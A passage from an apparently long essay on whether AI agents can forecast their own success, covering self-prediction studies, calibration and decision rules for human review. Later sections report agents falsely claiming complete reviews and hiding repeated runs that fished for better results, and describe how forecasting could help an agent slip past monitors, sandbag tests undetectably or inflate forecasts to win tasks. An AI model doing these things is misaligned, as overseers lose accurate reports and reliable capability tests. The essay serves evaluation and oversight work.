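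Each model trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and a second model trained on the same examples. Both were then tested on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being better at the task. More examples wouldn't have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

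After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behavior, Binder and colleagues also changed that behavior by training the model on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, though it had never been trained to predict the new behavior. If the model had only memorized facts about itself, its predictions would still have described its old behavior.

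One suggestion is that models predict their own behavior by simulating themselves. To predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This isn't mysterious, since model A's answers come from its own network, which another model, B, would have to imitate.

Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than a constant guess when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. These depend on many tokens the model has not yet produced. A long software task is a far more extreme case because its outcome also depends on files and error messages the agent has not yet seen.

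Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would abandon its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. For each model, the other model predicted these effects just as well after training on that model's record. So even for behavior, privileged access seems limited to what a model can work out in a single short step.

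### Little advantage in predicting right answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the cross-prediction test to the MMLU exam by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. When the models saw the answer as well as the question, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Qwen also scored higher on the exam, with 72% against Llama's 66%, so it was presumably better at recognizing wrong answers.

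To remove that advantage, Xiao and colleagues hid the answers. Qwen (69.0% accuracy) and Llama (69.35%) then predicted Llama's results about equally well, and they also predicted Qwen's results about equally well. The researchers conclude that models have little self-knowledge of this kind.

However, an advantage would be hard to detect in this comparison. Llama answered 66% of the questions correctly, so a forecaster that always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time. Predicting from the questions alone, both models did only slightly better than that.

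### Questions on which models disagree

These results can all be true, partly because the researchers asked models to predict different things. A model can work out a short answer internally and read off its second character, but that doesn't show whether the answer is true, which depends on the world. Binder and colleagues also make this distinction.

The other part of the explanation is that a test on all questions can hide a small advantage. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. The researchers trained probes to predict a model's success from either its own activations after it had read the question or another model's activations. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave a clear advantage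 for only one of the three models on factual questions, and for none on math.

They then looked only at the questions where one model was right and the other was wrong. The model's own activations were more informative on these questions in all nine factual comparisons (three models on three sets of questions), by about 5%. The model's own activations still had no advantage on math.

Testing only on questions where the models disagree exaggerates the benefit of access to the model's own state. On those questions, any sign in B's activations that B will succeed is a sign that A will fail, but the probe learned to treat it as a sign that A will succeed. The result is therefore better evidence that the advantage exists than of how much it matters. For ordinary factual questions, another model's activations would predict a model's success almost as well as its own.

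Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difference between factual questions and math problems comes from memory. Two models may have memorized different facts, and each model's activations could show whether it has found the fact it needs. This explanation fits the finding that the advantage on factual questions appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones. With a math problem, there may be little to retrieve before the model starts working, so its activations would mostly reflect how hard the problem looks.

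### Confident errors

Yax and colleagues examined what a forecaster picks up from its training by comparing its forecasts with two properties of the original model's answers. One was accuracy, meaning the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other was output consistency, which they calculate from the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ of the $M$ options as

$$1+\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i}{\log M}.$$

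Output consistency is 0 if all the options are equally probable, and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. If the 97% option is correct, the model's accuracy is 0.97, and if not, it is 0.01. A forecaster that predicts success from consistency will give both cases the same high chance of success.

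The ten models had about 3 to 9 billion parameters. Training raised the correlation with accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. It used general science questions, medical questions (MedMCQA) or arithmetic, and always held out some categories for testing. The held-out medical categories were separate specialties such as ophthalmology. The held-out arithmetic category was easy multiplication, which is similar to the addition, subtraction and harder multiplication in the training set.

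The difference is clear in Qwen3.5-9B. On the medical test questions, its forecasts correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models generally followed the same pattern.

The medical forecasts form a U shape when plotted against accuracy, because they are high for questions the model reliably gets right and also for many it reliably gets wrong. No forecast falls below 25%, the success rate of a random guess among four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions is close to zero. The forecaster detects the model's uncertainty but often misses its confident errors.

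Yax and colleagues then tested every trained forecaster on all the datasets. The forecasts of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. The forecasts of models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every dataset. Across 38,581 test questions, forecasts shifted from tracking accuracy toward tracking consistency as the questions became less similar to those in training. This shift had a correlation of 0.49 with distance from the training questions, so distance explains part of it, but the study doesn't establish how much each signal contributes to a forecast. Forecasts also began to track consistency early in training, while they took longer to track accuracy and did so only on familiar questions.

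Yax and colleagues describe the use of consistency as *first-person* metacognition (assessing one's own thinking), because the model reads a property of its own state. They liken the use of accuracy on familiar questions to *third-person* metacognition, in which the model learns its own record much as an observer could. They note that knowing someone's taste in films doesn't necessarily tell you what food they like.

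Forecasts read from the middle of the network give some support to the view that the model learns about itself. Compared with forecasts read from the end, they still tracked the model's consistency but mostly stopped tracking its accuracy, so the signal is not just a copy of the final answer probabilities. A cross-prediction test would be a stronger check, because different models may be uncertain about the same questions.

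A model can rely on consistency and still have learned to forecast as well as its internal information allows. If it is right on 80% of the unfamiliar questions it answers consistently, and nothing inside it distinguishes the other 20%, then 80% is the best possible forecast for each of these questions. Training on more forecasts can't reveal a false belief that the model can't tell from a true one. To find such errors, a forecaster needs outside evidence, such as graded answers to similar questions.

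The models answered these multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to agents. An agent can test its work and find that something it was confident about is false.

### What a behavioral record teaches

Knowing how other models do on a subject can predict a model's success better than asking the model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar had twelve models predict how their behavior would vary across situations. One of the nine evaluations measured how often the models answered exam questions correctly in different subjects. The table shows the average correlation between several kinds of predictions and a model's actual success rates.

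| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual success rates, averaged | 0.83 |

The other models' predictions probably did better partly because averaging removes some of the noise in individual predictions. There was also very little to learn that was specific to one model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in success rates between subjects was particular to one model. The models did poorly on the same subjects, even if they often missed different questions within a subject.

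They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior, mainly how readily they agreed with various kinds of statements. The models became better at predicting this tendency in new categories, but the training also changed the tendency itself. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85). Llama-3.3-70B, whose behavior changed most, had predictions that correlated more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74). A developer who trains a model to predict its success should therefore measure its success rate again afterwards.

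The improvement didn't extend reliably to other evaluations, including the one on exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on 30,000 hypothetical questions. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its descriptions of its general behavior and its actual behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern.

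One hypothesis is that a model computes its next response while reading the prompt, so training only has to connect that computation to the prediction. The model would not compute a rate across many situations during a single response, so it could only memorize that rate. If this is correct, a model could learn to read its uncertainty about a short answer, but would have to learn from experience how often it finishes a certain kind of long task.

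### Choosing when to answer

Christopher Ackerman uses games to test whether models act on information about their own success. In one, the Delegate Game, a model can pass a question to a teammate.

In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on these games, eight of eleven models did better than chance by delegating on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. Part of the difference came from models that delegated too often or too rarely, which lowers the team's score even if the model has a good sense of what it knows.

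Ackerman therefore also measured the correlation between whether a model chose to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly before the game. Most models had a correlation above zero on every set of questions, but the highest correlation was 0.32. If a model knows half the answers and delegates half the questions, a correlation of 0.32 means it makes the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

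Some of this may come from visible features of the question, such as its length. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* reports that most models' decisions still reflected their earlier uncertainty after Ackerman controlled for such features. This makes it more likely that the models use an internal signal. But question length doesn't capture everything that makes a question look hard, and another model might have chosen to delegate the same questions.

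Another of Ackerman's games, the Second Chance Game, is harder to pass by judging difficulty. He shows the model a question it has already answered and tells it that its answer was wrong, but not what it had answered. To avoid repeating that answer, the model has to predict what it would have said. As a comparison, he told the model that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. Several recent models changed their answers more often when told that they had been wrong than when told that their answer had been lost.

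This suggests that the models could anticipate their own answers, though there are other ways to succeed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 may simply have answered more randomly, since their token probabilities were more spread out during the game. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the other two models with available token probabilities, became less random, which rules out that explanation for them.

### Raising and lowering confidence

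The games show that confidence and decisions are correlated, but not that one causes the other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested for causation by changing a model's internal state.

They first gave four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded the probability of the chosen option after correcting it for miscalibration. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. The researchers modeled the chance of abstaining as

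$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1c+b_2d)}},$$

where $c$ is the model's earlier confidence and $d$ is the share of 20 attempts in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. If the models had abstained only on questions that are hard in general, $d$ would have explained their choices. Confidence had an effect about ten times as large as the alternatives, which also included the topic of the question and how easily a search could find relevant information.

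For the causal test, the researchers chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred it. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so a difference between the groups couldn't reflect whether it was right. They subtracted Gemma's average activations on the second group from its average on the first and added the result to its activations on other questions, a technique called *activation steering*. Gemma abstained less often when steered toward high confidence and more often when steered the other way.

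An analysis of the mechanism attributed the effect mainly to a shift of probability between abstaining and the four answers. This nearly restates the result, because Gemma abstains when abstaining is its most probable option. The researchers had also selected the two groups by how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining. The steering may therefore have directly changed Gemma's willingness to answer, as well as any estimate of whether it was right.

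A model's stated confidence appears to have a similar mixture of meanings. In the same study, stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for answer probabilities, though it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a follow-up with Gemma 4 31B that isolated the part of the activations related to stated confidence but not to answer probabilities. Lowering that part made the model abstain more often, while raising it had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. A stated confidence of 90% may therefore partly reflect how ready the model is to commit to an answer.

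### What activations add to difficulty

Activations seem to contain a little more information about success than a model's outputs do. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared predictions from output signals alone with predictions that also used activations. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether certain identifiers existed in a database, it raised the AUROC by less than 0.005. Activations alone predicted errors well on that task, but predictions from the identifier alone already reached an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. A probe can therefore predict errors well while detecting little more than what the question is about.

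*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for difficulty directly. Looped models pass a text through the same layers several times. Early in the model's reasoning, its activations added little to forecasts across different questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain because it is the same for both. So an agent like Hathidara's, whose forecasts mainly ranked tasks, might still have information in its activations about which attempts will succeed.

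### What self-knowledge can mean here

Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly reports being bad at three-digit multiplication. They don't count this as introspection if the model learned it from negative feedback, because another model could draw the same conclusion from the same feedback. The report is still accurate information about what the model can do. People also learn much of what they know about their own abilities by noticing where they fail.

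Trained models have self-knowledge in this ordinary sense. Privileged access is a stronger claim. The evidence supports it for short, simple outputs and, to a small extent, for whether a model can recall a fact. There is no good evidence yet that a model has privileged access to its chance of completing a long task. Neither kind of self-knowledge gives a model a general way to notice errors it makes with full confidence.

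A forecast can be useful without coming from self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained one forecaster, based on Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models, with each model's full response as input. On average, its AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of forecasters trained on a single model's answers, though it was also trained on eight times as many examples. Adding the identity of the model that wrote the answer to the input made no meaningful difference. The forecaster's predictions for Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight, were better calibrated than that model's own token probabilities (an ECE of 0.029 instead of 0.073). It transferred less well to new kinds of questions, where it needed some graded examples to correct its calibration.

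Someone choosing between models needs to know more than how hard each question is. In the earlier example, A and B each answered 70% of the questions correctly, and on 20% of the questions only one of them was right. Forecasts based only on difficulty give both models the same chance, so choosing by them still gets 70% right. Forecasts that correctly predicted which model would succeed would raise this to 80%. Some of the information needed for those forecasts could come from the two models' records, and the rest would have to come from the models themselves.

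An outside forecaster may even predict a model's confident errors better than the model itself can. A model that learned something false will tend to judge its own wrong answer correct, while a forecaster that learned the fact correctly can recognize the mistake. This only works when the two models make different errors, which happens less often because current models agree at a high rate.

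## What would change if agents could predict their own success?

Accurate forecasts would help people decide which tasks to give an agent and which results to check. They would also make an agent more useful to an attacker. An agent with a stake in its own forecast might have a reason to distort it.

### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose that a correct result brings a gain of $b$, a wrong one causes a loss of $c$, and leaving the task alone brings neither. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt is worth $pb-(1-p)c$ on average. This is positive exactly when

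$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

The threshold is 50% if the gain from a success equals the loss from a failure, and 90% if the loss is nine times the gain. Kalai and colleagues chose their penalties for wrong answers to produce a given threshold, but here the gain and loss determine it.

Failed work that looks finished can do a lot of harm. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes how researchers at Northwestern University tested coding agents on 112 real security bugs. A patch can stop the crash that revealed a bug and still leave the flaw in place. The researchers consider such a patch worse than none, because it makes people think the problem is solved. Among Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash, a third failed the tests that the project's maintainers had written for the fix. Someone who knows only that the crash has stopped should therefore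 give one of these patches about a two-thirds chance of being right. Installing it is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong patch is less than twice the benefit of a right one.

The forecast also has to be about the result that the user wants. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports on a study by METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. Four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. They also approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted. If half of the passing patches are acceptable and none of the failing ones are, a patch with an 80% chance of passing the tests has only a 40% chance of being acceptable. If accepting a bad patch does as much harm as accepting a good one does good,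 the user should turn this patch down, but an accurate forecast of the test result would lead her to accept it.

### A thousand patches

GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% were correct. Suppose a user has 1,000 such patches, and she gains one unit for each correct patch she accepts and loses one for each wrong one. If every forecast is 73%, she accepts them all, expecting to gain 730 − 270 = 460 units, but loses 650 − 350 = 300 units.

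| What the user does | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all, on a 73% forecast | 350 | 650 | −300 |
| Rejects all, on a 35% forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows a judge that approves 67% of right patches and 48% of wrong ones | 235 | 312 | −78 |
| Has perfect foresight | 350 | 0 | +350 |

Calibration alone can correct the average forecast from 73% to 35%, which saves her 300 units because she then rejects every patch. She can get the other 350 units only if she can tell right patches from wrong ones.

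To make a profit here, a judge must approve right patches at least 650/350, or about 1.9, times as often as wrong ones, so being somewhat better than chance isn't enough. The judge in the third row has the approval rates of SWE-Critix on one of its test sets, where the ratio was 1.4. With that judge, the user would do better to reject every patch.

### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models make good choices of this kind. They offered each model nine contracts, one after another, to solve Python tasks from BigCodeBench. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the solution was correct. The model could see all earlier contracts throughout.

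The researchers ran 512 trials, one for every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine contracts, so half of the tasks were solvable overall. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 per trial.

The models' decisions made sense given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. Each model quite consistently accepted contracts with forecasts above a certain threshold and declined the rest. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract, although the model could complete only half of the tasks.

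Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had reduced its acceptance rate to about 50%, the rate it would have with perfect foresight, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profits stayed near zero. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also learned to earn much more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

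The profits rose mainly because the models became more cautious, since their AUROCs improved only slightly or not at all. Caution can raise profits even if a model gets no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. If a model accepts a share $H$ of the solvable tasks and a share $F$ of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is $(H-F)/2$ dollars. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones earns 2.5 cents. If it raises its threshold and accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents. Its forecasts may rank the tasks in the same order in both cases, but the ranking has little effect on profit when the model accepts nearly every task.

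Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models are averse to risk. At its threshold $p_T$, a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if $u(w)$ is the value that it places on having earned $w$ dollars,

$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

For example, a model with no earnings that accepts only when its predicted chance of success is above 70% acts as if losing a dollar mattered about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. By this measure, every model was risk-averse at every level of earnings.

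Another explanation is that a model discounts its own forecasts. If it has seen itself succeed at only half of the tasks it forecast at 70%, it can sensibly refuse tasks with lower forecasts without being averse to risk. Discounting and risk aversion lead to the same choices in this experiment. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a stated forecast may differ from the confidence that guides a model's decisions.

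The experiment also made good choices easier than they would be in practice. The models gave the forecast and the decision in the same short reply, which makes the two more likely to agree. The instructions told the models that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that they should be more careful in future. Almost every solvable task had been solved by all the models in the original set, and none of those models had solved any of the unsolvable ones. A model could therefore do well by judging which tasks are hard in general, without any information about its own abilities.

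### Handing over, asking and stopping

These decisions matter more as people give agents longer tasks. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kaddour and colleagues cite METR's earlier estimate that the time horizon had doubled every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

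A task at a model's horizon has a 50% chance of success by definition, so its expected gain equals its expected loss when success and failure have equal stakes. Users who give better models longer tasks will stay close to that point, and failures will remain common. The horizon also depends on how the work is judged. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success was measured by automated tests, and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers.

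An agent that is likely to fail can hand the task to a stronger model or ask a person for help. Suppose that this raises the chance of success from $p$ to $q$ and costs an extra $k$. If someone is going to attempt the task either way, the help is worth having when

$$(q-p)(b+c)>k.$$

If a success is worth $20 and a failure costs $20, a stronger model that costs $4 more is worth using only if it is at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. A question that takes up $2 of someone's time must raise the chance of success by at least 5 points. A low forecast alone doesn't justify asking, because the benefit depends on how much help would raise the chance. If help would only raise it from 10% to 12%, the agent should usually drop the task.

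Deployed agents already ask for help. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. People seem to supervise complex work less closely. Among agents that use Anthropic's models through its API, 87% of tool calls on simple tasks involved some human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones.

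These pauses don't show that Claude can predict its own success. According to Darwin, a software vendor that summarized the study, Claude stopped most often to offer a choice of approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information (21%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). An agent can detect that a request is vague without being able to predict whether it will complete the task. TechRadar reports that Anthropic stresses the importance of training models to recognize their uncertainty.

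A user who watches an agent's forecasts during a long task also has to decide when to stop it. If $k$ is now the cost of finishing the work from the current point, continuing pays when

$$p>\frac{c+k}{b+c}.$$

This rule leaves out money already spent, so the threshold for continuing falls as the attempt nears its end. Suppose a success is worth $10, a complete attempt costs $4, and a failure costs a further $2. The threshold is 50% at the start and 25% once $3 has been spent. An agent whose forecast has dropped from 55% to 30% by then should continue.

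A good self-assessment helps only if the agent acts on it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had found many of the same problems when reviewing their own drafts, but they added caveats and continued in unpromising directions. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that on one paper, ten rounds of self-review never produced a recommendation to accept. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline.

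In the contract experiment, models acted on their forecasts when the choice was a simple yes or no. These research agents weren't prompted to reconsider, and changing course would have meant giving up days of work. Their experiment covers only two papers, but it suggests that better forecasts won't necessarily lead to better decisions. Developers may have to build the decision into the system, for example by requiring a new plan whenever the forecast falls below a threshold.

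### Where to spend human review

People can't check everything that agents produce. Suppose that a reviewer always discovers whether a patch is right. Without a review, the user gets either 0 or $pb-(1-p)c$, whichever is larger. With a review, she accepts the patch only if it is right, and gets $pb$ on average. The review is therefore worth the smaller of

$$pb\quad\text{and}\quad(1-p)c.$$

These are equal when $p=c/(b+c)$, so a review is worth most for a patch at that threshold. If $b$ and $c$ are both one unit, a review is worth 0.5 units when the forecast is 50%, and 0.1 units when it is 10% or 90%.

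If the user with 1,000 patches can review only 200 of them and knows only their average chance of success, 35%, each review is worth 0.35 units, for a total of 70. If accurate forecasts divide the patches into 400 with a 50% chance and 600 with a 25% chance, she can choose all 200 from the first group and gain 100 units for the same amount of reviewing.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest sending patches with low forecasts to human reviewers and automatically accepting those with high forecasts. This is sensible for patches that the user would otherwise accept, but a patch with a 5% chance of success should be discarded rather than reviewed. Automatic acceptance is the larger danger. In their study, 72% of the forecasts on failed patches were 70% or higher after an ordinary review, so accepting every patch with such a forecast would have let most of the failures through. A search for bugs reduced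 this share to 45%.

Agreement between models is a poor sign that their predictions are reliable. Before starting work, GPT, Gemini and Claude all made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-search prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Agents that overstate their work

A user often sees only the agent's final report, which can be wrong about what the agent has already done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a set of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to read them all. The researchers compared each report with the record of the agent's tool calls.

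In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it. The agent ended 52.8% of these incomplete runs by explicitly and falsely claiming a complete review, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in the remaining fifth. The prompts didn't pressure the agents to hide anything, and asked them to report how they had chosen what to review.

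The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, so the false claims were accompanied by worse reviews. A language model judged the wording of the reports and may have made some mistakes, but no judgment was needed to determine which files an agent had opened, because this was recorded.

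These agents already had the list of files they had opened, so they didn't have to predict anything. Better forecasting alone might therefore not improve such reports. Users can instead have a program count the unopened files and add the number to the report, which is simpler than forecasting.

Research agents have overstated their results too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test by Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Fable 5 achieved none of the paper's improvement, and Sol achieved at most 35%, or 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training.

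Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Both agents also left out most of the evidence that their methods weren't working. Owen and Bye point out that researchers had to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

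AI companies ask their models to do better. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says they should express uncertainty when it matters, and it ranks a confident wrong answer below no answer. That ranking implies a positive loss $c$ in the rule for acting. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and honest about what it did and didn't do.

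The companies also publish evidence that their models' claims about their work can be unreliable. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic measured "false completion claims" in the reports it released with its Claude 5 models, and acknowledged in one of them that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its helper agents without checking them. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the unwanted behaviors it found in coding work.

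### Help for an attacker

The ability to foresee failure is useful for any purpose, including harmful ones. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack in which a single failed action can alert the defenders. The loss $c$ is then very large, so the attacker needs an agent that acts only when it is almost certain to succeed.

Suppose an attacking agent has ten possible actions, five with a 95% chance of success and five with a 50% chance, and needs three successes without a failure. If it can't tell the actions apart and picks three at random, it has about a 37% chance of succeeding at all three. Being able to identify the five more reliable actions and choose from those would raise its chance to 86%, even if it were no better at carrying out any of the ten.

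The same reasoning applies to a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It might try to evade the people and programs that monitor it, and a failed attempt could expose it. An overconfident agent would tend to act too early and get caught. Barkan and colleagues think overconfidence currently limits this risk, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly and that some models already make better decisions after a few failures.

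It isn't clear how far forecasts learned on ordinary tasks would help here. Trained forecasters often become badly calibrated on new kinds of questions, and an agent whose first failure exposes it gets few chances to learn how a monitoring system reacts. But to identify the safest of several actions, an agent needs discrimination rather than good calibration, and discrimination tends to hold up better on new subjects. Barkan and colleagues propose measuring this directly by asking models for forecasts in tests where they try to slip harmful code past a monitor.

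### Pretending to be less able

A model that can predict its own success can also hide its abilities. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards each one needs, and a model might deliberately score below its true ability on these tests, which is called *sandbagging*.

Overconfidence makes this harder to do precisely. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a test's questions but believes it can solve 90%, and it wants to score 50% to look like an ordinary, weaker model. It would deliberately fail four of every nine questions it expects to solve. If it chooses these without knowing which questions it would have missed anyway, it scores 70% × 5/9, or about 39%, whereas a model with accurate forecasts would hit its target. Barkan and colleagues expect overconfidence to make current models undershoot noticeably, which could reveal that they are failing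 on purpose.

Checking a model's forecasts against its results wouldn't necessarily reveal the deception. If a model forecasts 30% on tasks where its true chance is 80%, and then tries its best, the mismatch soon becomes obvious. But if it deliberately fails five of every eight tasks, it succeeds 30% of the time and its forecasts look perfectly calibrated. Good calibration is therefore evidence that a model can predict how often it will succeed, which may be less often than it could. To measure what it could do, evaluators need a separate way to make the model try, such as training it on the task.

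### When the forecast decides who gets the work

Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can influence whether its own forecast comes true. If the forecast's score has too much weight in training, the agent can be rewarded for failing on purpose. Deployment adds another problem, because the forecast may determine whether the agent gets the task.

Suppose a user gives an agent every task that the agent forecasts at least a 50% chance of completing successfully. If the agent forecasts $q$ and does the task, it earns $1-(q-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It earns nothing if it doesn't do the task. For a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest forecast therefore earns nothing, while a forecast of 50% gets the agent the task and earns 0.75 whether it succeeds or fails.

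A pure penalty, $-(q-Y)^2$, reverses the incentive. On a task with a 60% chance of success, an honest agent loses 0.24 points on average, while an agent that forecasts 49% avoids the task and loses nothing. In both cases, the Brier score is proper if the agent does the task whatever it forecasts, but not if the forecast determines whether there will be an outcome to score.

One remedy is to give the agent the same payoffs as the user: $b$ for a success, $-c$ for a failure and 0 for a task it doesn't do. The agent then benefits from getting a task exactly when the user benefits from assigning it. But all forecasts on the same side of the threshold lead to the same result, so a forecast of 95% no longer indicates a higher chance of success than one of 55%.

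To get honest numbers as well, the user can draw the threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1 after the agent has made its forecast. If $q$ is above $t$, the agent does the task, earning $1-t$ for a success and losing $t$ for a failure. Its expected payoff from doing the task is $p(1-t)-(1-p)t=p-t$, and the average over all thresholds is

$$\int_0^q(p-t)\,dt=pq-\frac{q^2}{2}=\frac{p^2}{2}-\frac{(q-p)^2}{2}.$$

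This is largest when $q=p$, and the penalty for a false forecast is again a squared error. Economists use a similar method to find out how much people are really willing to pay. But a random threshold sometimes gives the agent a task it will almost certainly fail and withholds one it would almost certainly complete. The user can make these mistakes rarer by drawing the threshold at random for a small share of tasks and using the real threshold, with rewards of the same form, for the rest. An honest forecast is still the best one, as long as the agent can't tell which tasks have the random threshold.

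A forecast can also change the chance of success, which makes it a *performative* prediction. Suppose a task has a 30% chance of success if the agent works alone and 80% if a person helps, and a person helps whenever the forecast is below 50%. No forecast can be accurate, because the agent succeeds 80% of the time if it forecasts below 50% and 30% of the time otherwise. The agent gets its best expected Brier score by forecasting exactly 50%, even though it then works alone and succeeds 30% of the time.

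The user can avoid this by asking for two forecasts, one with help and one without. Only one of them can be checked on each task, so a few tasks have to be assigned at random to get help or go without it. Otherwise the agent could give any forecast for the option that never happens.

These incentives don't explain the overconfidence described earlier, because most of those models gained nothing by giving a high forecast. They could matter if developers train agents on the results of deployed work, or if users choose between competing agents by their forecasts. An agent that honestly forecasts 60% would lose the task to one that exaggerates its forecast to 80%. Even if no agent exaggerates, the highest of several forecasts is often too high by chance.

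### A forecaster with no stake in the task

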